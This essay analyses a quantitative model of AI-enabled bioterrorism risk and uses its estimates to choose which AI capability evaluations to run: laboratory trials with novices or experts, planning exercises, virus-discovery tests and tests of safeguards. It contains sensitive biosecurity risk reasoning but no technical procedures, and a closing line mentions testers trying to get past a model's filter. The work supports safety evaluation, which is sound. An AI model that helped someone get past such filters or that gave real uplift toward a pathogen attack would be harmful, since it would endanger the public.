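Righetti multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money and a given level of education. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory. O is the share of those who would also overcome real-world difficulties, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. R is the rate at which people make a serious attempt, meaning at least a month of effort. E is the probability that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

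Only L, O and E are links of a threat chain. A and R together give the number of attempts, and D is the harm from a success. The links are conditional, as they should be. For example, Righetti raises his estimate of O for people without PhDs because anyone who has succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable.

He estimates most of the parameters separately for three groups: biologists whose PhDs involved laboratory work, people with a bachelor's degree in STEM (science, technology, engineering or mathematics), and everyone else. His tables are slightly inconsistent in places, and these values come from the detailed estimates.

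| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: escalation into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

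The evidence for these numbers is very uneven. A is based on US statistics about degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world, and D on records of natural epidemics. For O, Righetti looked at how often terrorists had succeeded. One database records 581 attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48 cases. For R, he compared epidemic terrorism with other rare kinds of violence, such as plots to assassinate US presidents. E draws heavily on private conversations with experts. He multiplies three rough probabilities of 40%, 50% and 80% to get 16%, which he rounds to about 20%.

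There was almost no direct evidence about L when he wrote, so he used an earlier estimate by 12 experts, error rates in other skilled work such as surgery, and a survey. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. Their median answers implied success rates of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates, but individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

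L also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that half of those still trying give up each time the required effort doubles, so of the people who put in a month, 32% last three months, 16% last six and 8% last a year. The median survey respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. The 16% who last at least six months therefore account for about 85% of STEM graduates' successes. To raise L much, an AI system would have to help people succeed within the first three to six months.

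### From 0.15% to 1.0%

Righetti's simulation, which drew values from his ranges, gave a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%, and about 2,000 expected deaths a year. His single best guesses don't multiply exactly to these results (for example, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, not 2,000), so the simulated results are better to quote.

He then supposed that an AI system had crossed two thresholds. It would count as a laboratory coach if, in a three-month randomised trial, it raised STEM graduates' success rate at producing a virus from 1% to 11%. It would count as an operations coach if STEM graduates using it could write, in two weeks, attack plans that judges scored 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

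With both kinds of coaching and no new safeguards, the annual probability rises to about 1.0% and expected deaths to 14,000. The US government's disaster agency values a life at about $8.75 million for planning purposes, so the extra 12,000 deaths come to roughly $100 billion a year. Righetti compares this with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The deaths meet that definition more clearly than the dollar figure does.

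Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were lower than Righetti's, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. At the same value per life, the extra 6,000 deaths come to about $52 billion, so a company with a $100 billion threshold for acting would act on Righetti's estimates but not on the reviewers'. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates in a draft before giving their own, so the similarity between the two sets is weaker evidence that either is right.

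GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, his employer's web summary of the work, gives a third set of figures. It reports his own result as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. The full document gives the higher probabilities.

### Where the uncertainty lies

Righetti doesn't calculate how much each parameter contributes to the uncertainty in the total. The shares below come from a separate calculation that applies the log-variance method to his 90% intervals. It treats the parameters as independent and lognormal, and combines A, L and O into the number of people capable of an attack.

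| Parameter | 90% interval | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of log-variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 0.03–3 per million a year | 100 | 40% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 100 | 40% |
| Capable people | 23,000–405,000 | 18 | 16% |
| Escalation into an epidemic | 10–40% | 4 | 4% |

The interval for the attempt rate is the one for PhDs. The intervals for the other two groups are lower but also span a factor of 100, so the attempt rate's share is the same if all three rates rise and fall together. If they vary separately, a high rate in one group will often offset a low rate in another, and the true share will be smaller. The simulation shows some sign of this, since its 90% interval for expected deaths spans a factor of only about 240, while the four intervals in the table imply a factor of about 1,400.

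The shares also depend on which outcome the decision-maker cares about. If it is the probability of an epidemic, the death toll no longer matters, and the attempt rate accounts for 68% of the uncertainty, capable people for 26% and escalation for 6%. If it is the number of deaths, and the death toll could plausibly reach 100 million, the death toll's share would rise to 60%. None of these changes makes capable people the largest source of uncertainty.

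### What each rule selects

An evaluator who tests the most uncertain links would choose the attempt rate and the death toll, which an AI evaluator can hardly test. No experiment on an AI model can show how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti suggests that government agencies might learn more about the attempt rate from private information, but he expects it to be harder to narrow down than the other parameters.

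Knowing the exact attempt rate could easily change a company's decision. If the rate were ten times the model's estimate in every group, the same coaching would cause about 120,000 extra deaths a year instead of 12,000. But the expected value of any test the company could run is close to zero, because the result would barely change anyone's estimate of the rate.

Righetti doesn't give costs for his proposed tests, but the planning exercise is probably the cheapest. It takes two weeks and needs no laboratory, while the virus-production trial takes three months. But it covers only part of the operational link, because the judges score a written plan and nobody has to obtain anything or avoid detection.

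For STEM graduates, laboratory work is the link most likely to break. They get past it 1% of the time, compared with 26% for operations and 20% for escalation. For PhDs, laboratory work and escalation tie at 20%.

Laboratory work is also the most uncertain link an evaluator can test. For STEM graduates, L ranges from 0.1% to 4%, a factor of 40. O ranges from 10% to 70%, a factor of seven, and the number of people ranges from 10 million to 40 million, a factor of four. L therefore accounts for about 70% of the log-variance in the number of capable STEM graduates. For PhDs, L and the number of people each account for about 46%, because Righetti is much less sure how many PhDs have relevant skills and enough money.

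An AI system can also change L directly, but the size of the population doesn't depend on AI. So a laboratory trial looks like the right choice, as long as its result could change what the company does.

### What a laboratory trial could change

Suppose the company will add expensive safeguards if AI coaching would cause extra deaths valued at $100 billion or more a year. The two coaching thresholds together raise the estimate just above that amount, but part of the increase comes from several other changes. Righetti assumes that a system able to coach STEM graduates would also double PhDs' laboratory success rate to 40% and raise everyone else's to 1%. He also doubles the attempt rate among people without PhDs, because more of them might try if they expected to succeed.

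Multiplying his best guesses shows roughly how much each assumption adds. The table converts probabilities to deaths using 1.33 million deaths per epidemic, the ratio in his simulated results.

| Changes, added one after another | Annual chance of an epidemic | Extra deaths a year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% | 4,200 | $36 billion |
| Laboratory success rises in the other two groups | 0.68% | 7,000 | $62 billion |
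| Attempts by people without PhDs double | 1.13% | 13,000 | $114 billion |

The last row is a little higher than the simulation's 1.05% and 12,000 deaths, so the other rows are approximate. The first row is consistent with one of Righetti's charts, in which raising only STEM graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year.

A trial that found a ten-point rise would therefore not be enough to justify the safeguards under this rule. The company would also have to believe that other people would benefit and that more of them would try. One reviewer left the attempt rates unchanged because raising them seemed too speculative, and two others made the same point. Without higher attempt rates, the total stays at about $62 billion.

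The operational link also matters, even though Righetti leaves its probability unchanged. He reasons that AI coaching would bring less capable people to this link, which would lower the success rate, and that operational help would raise it by about the same amount. If the AI system gave no operational help and operational success among people without PhDs fell by half, to 13%, that would cancel the effect of the doubled attempts and bring the total back to about $62 billion.

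A laboratory trial is still the best place to start, because the other changes hardly matter without a large rise in laboratory success. If attempts by people without PhDs doubled but everyone's laboratory success stayed the same, the annual probability would rise only from 0.15% to about 0.19%. If the trial found a ten-point rise, the company could then test operational planning.

The trial would also be feasible. By the same calculation used for Hong and colleagues' trial, detecting a rise from 1% to 11% would take just under 90 people per group, or about 140 if the starting rate is nearer 5%. The interval in Hong and colleagues' trial excluded a ten-point rise, but that result applies only to models from mid-2025.

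### Novices or experienced biologists

Besides choosing a link, the evaluator must choose whom to recruit. There is a serious argument for testing experienced biologists, whom the public laboratory trials left out, before running another trial with novices.

Experienced people know what to ask a model and can tell when its answer is wrong. They may also need help with only one or two steps. If they can use a new capability before novices can, a company that waits for novices to succeed will notice the danger late. Not all the best-known suspects in past attacks were novices; the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher.

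Righetti's numbers give this argument some support. People with a relevant PhD make up less than one in a thousand of the people in his model, but by his best guesses they account for about three quarters of the present risk. They are 20 times as likely as STEM graduates to succeed in the laboratory, and he thinks they are 10 times as likely to make an attempt.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber PhDs. In the coaching scenario, people without PhDs account for about 88% of the added risk. PhDs also have less room to improve, because their laboratory success can rise at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%. Perfect laboratory help for PhDs alone would add about $55 billion a year, and perfect operational help as well would bring the total to about $91 billion, still below the company's threshold.

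Experienced people may not always gain first. In RAND's cyber trial, AI helped novices with the easiest chain more than it helped people with technical backgrounds. Experts may gain first on tasks that novices can't do even with help, while novices gain more on tasks that experts can already do. An evaluator who wants an early warning from experts should therefore test them on tasks they often fail.

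Experts are also harder to recruit and compare than novices. Novices with almost no laboratory experience are fairly interchangeable, but a researcher three years past a PhD and a professor with twenty years in virology are not. Random assignment would balance such differences in a large trial, but few experts can spare several months to take part.

One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half of them start with AI and half without, so the order doesn't bias the result. Comparing each expert's performance with AI to their own performance without it removes most of the problem of differing experience. But people learn from the first task, so the evaluator has to find two tasks that are equally hard but different enough that the learning doesn't matter much.

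Experts might also complete both tasks, in which case the trial would have to measure how much time AI saved. Righetti assumes that 32% of people persist for three months and 16% for six, so if AI cut the time someone needed from six months to three, twice as many people would persist for long enough.

A trial with experts has one statistical advantage: it could reveal a moderate increase in risk that a novice trial of the same size would probably miss. Doubling PhDs' laboratory success from 20% to 40% would add about as much risk as raising STEM graduates' success from 1% to 4.75%. Without a crossover, an evaluator would need about 80 participants per group to detect the change in PhDs, but about 310 to detect the change in STEM graduates.

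For the decision about safeguards at $100 billion, STEM graduates are still the better group to test. They are the only group in the model whose improvement alone could plausibly take the total past the threshold, though this would require a rise of about 27 points. A small crossover trial with PhDs would be more useful to a company or government that wanted an early warning and was prepared to act on a smaller increase.

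The model's three groups are also broad. An engineer who has never used a pipette and a biology graduate with a year of laboratory work both count as STEM graduates, with the same 1% chance of success. If AI mainly helps people with some practical experience, the group's average could hide a large rise in their chance of success. An evaluator could recruit both kinds of graduate and report their results separately.

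### What would move the choice

The preference for STEM graduates depends heavily on how often PhDs make attempts. At 0.3 attempts per million a year, doubling PhDs' laboratory success adds about $14 billion. If their rate were above about 2.2 per million, which is within Righetti's interval, it would add more than $100 billion. The laboratory would still be the link to test, but with experienced biologists instead of STEM graduates.

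A higher decision threshold could change which link to test. Righetti describes a third AI capability, virus discovery. An AI system would have this capability if experts used it to produce a design that most judges on a government-appointed panel thought could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. He assumes this would raise the chance of escalation from 20% to 30% and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. Together with the other two capabilities, it would bring expected deaths to about 52,000 a year and raise the value of the expected harm by roughly $440 billion over the baseline.

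Virus discovery alone would have a much smaller effect, because few people could make what the AI system designed. Applying the same proportional increase to the baseline gives about 7,400 deaths a year, or $47 billion in added harm. A company with a $100 billion threshold should therefore test laboratory work first. A company deciding whether to withhold a model might have a threshold of $300 billion, and the added harm from laboratory and operational coaching falls well short of that. If it already believed that its model could coach people through those links, it should test virus discovery.

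The six specialists who reviewed the model would have more reason to start with virus discovery. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 a year with laboratory and operational coaching, and to 68,000 when virus discovery was added. The first increase is valued at about $18 billion, so by their estimates even a ten-point rise in a laboratory trial would leave the company far below its threshold. These medians come from six people with very wide ranges, so they aren't conclusive, but they are reason enough for an evaluator to ask specialists about discovery before paying for a laboratory trial.

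Discovery is difficult to test well. The judges could only give an opinion, because nobody can safely check whether the design would spread among people. If those opinions were often wrong, even someone who agreed with the six specialists might do better to choose a laboratory trial, because it shows directly whether the participants succeeded.

The model also has no link for safeguards, since Righetti wanted to estimate the risk before a company adds any. A company that already has safeguards should add a link for them. In his main scenario, preventing even 5% of the added deaths would bring the total back to about $100 billion. If the company doesn't know whether its safeguards stop a tenth of would-be attackers or nine tenths, it should test them before the laboratory link. The result could change the decision, and testers can try to get past a filter without doing laboratory work.
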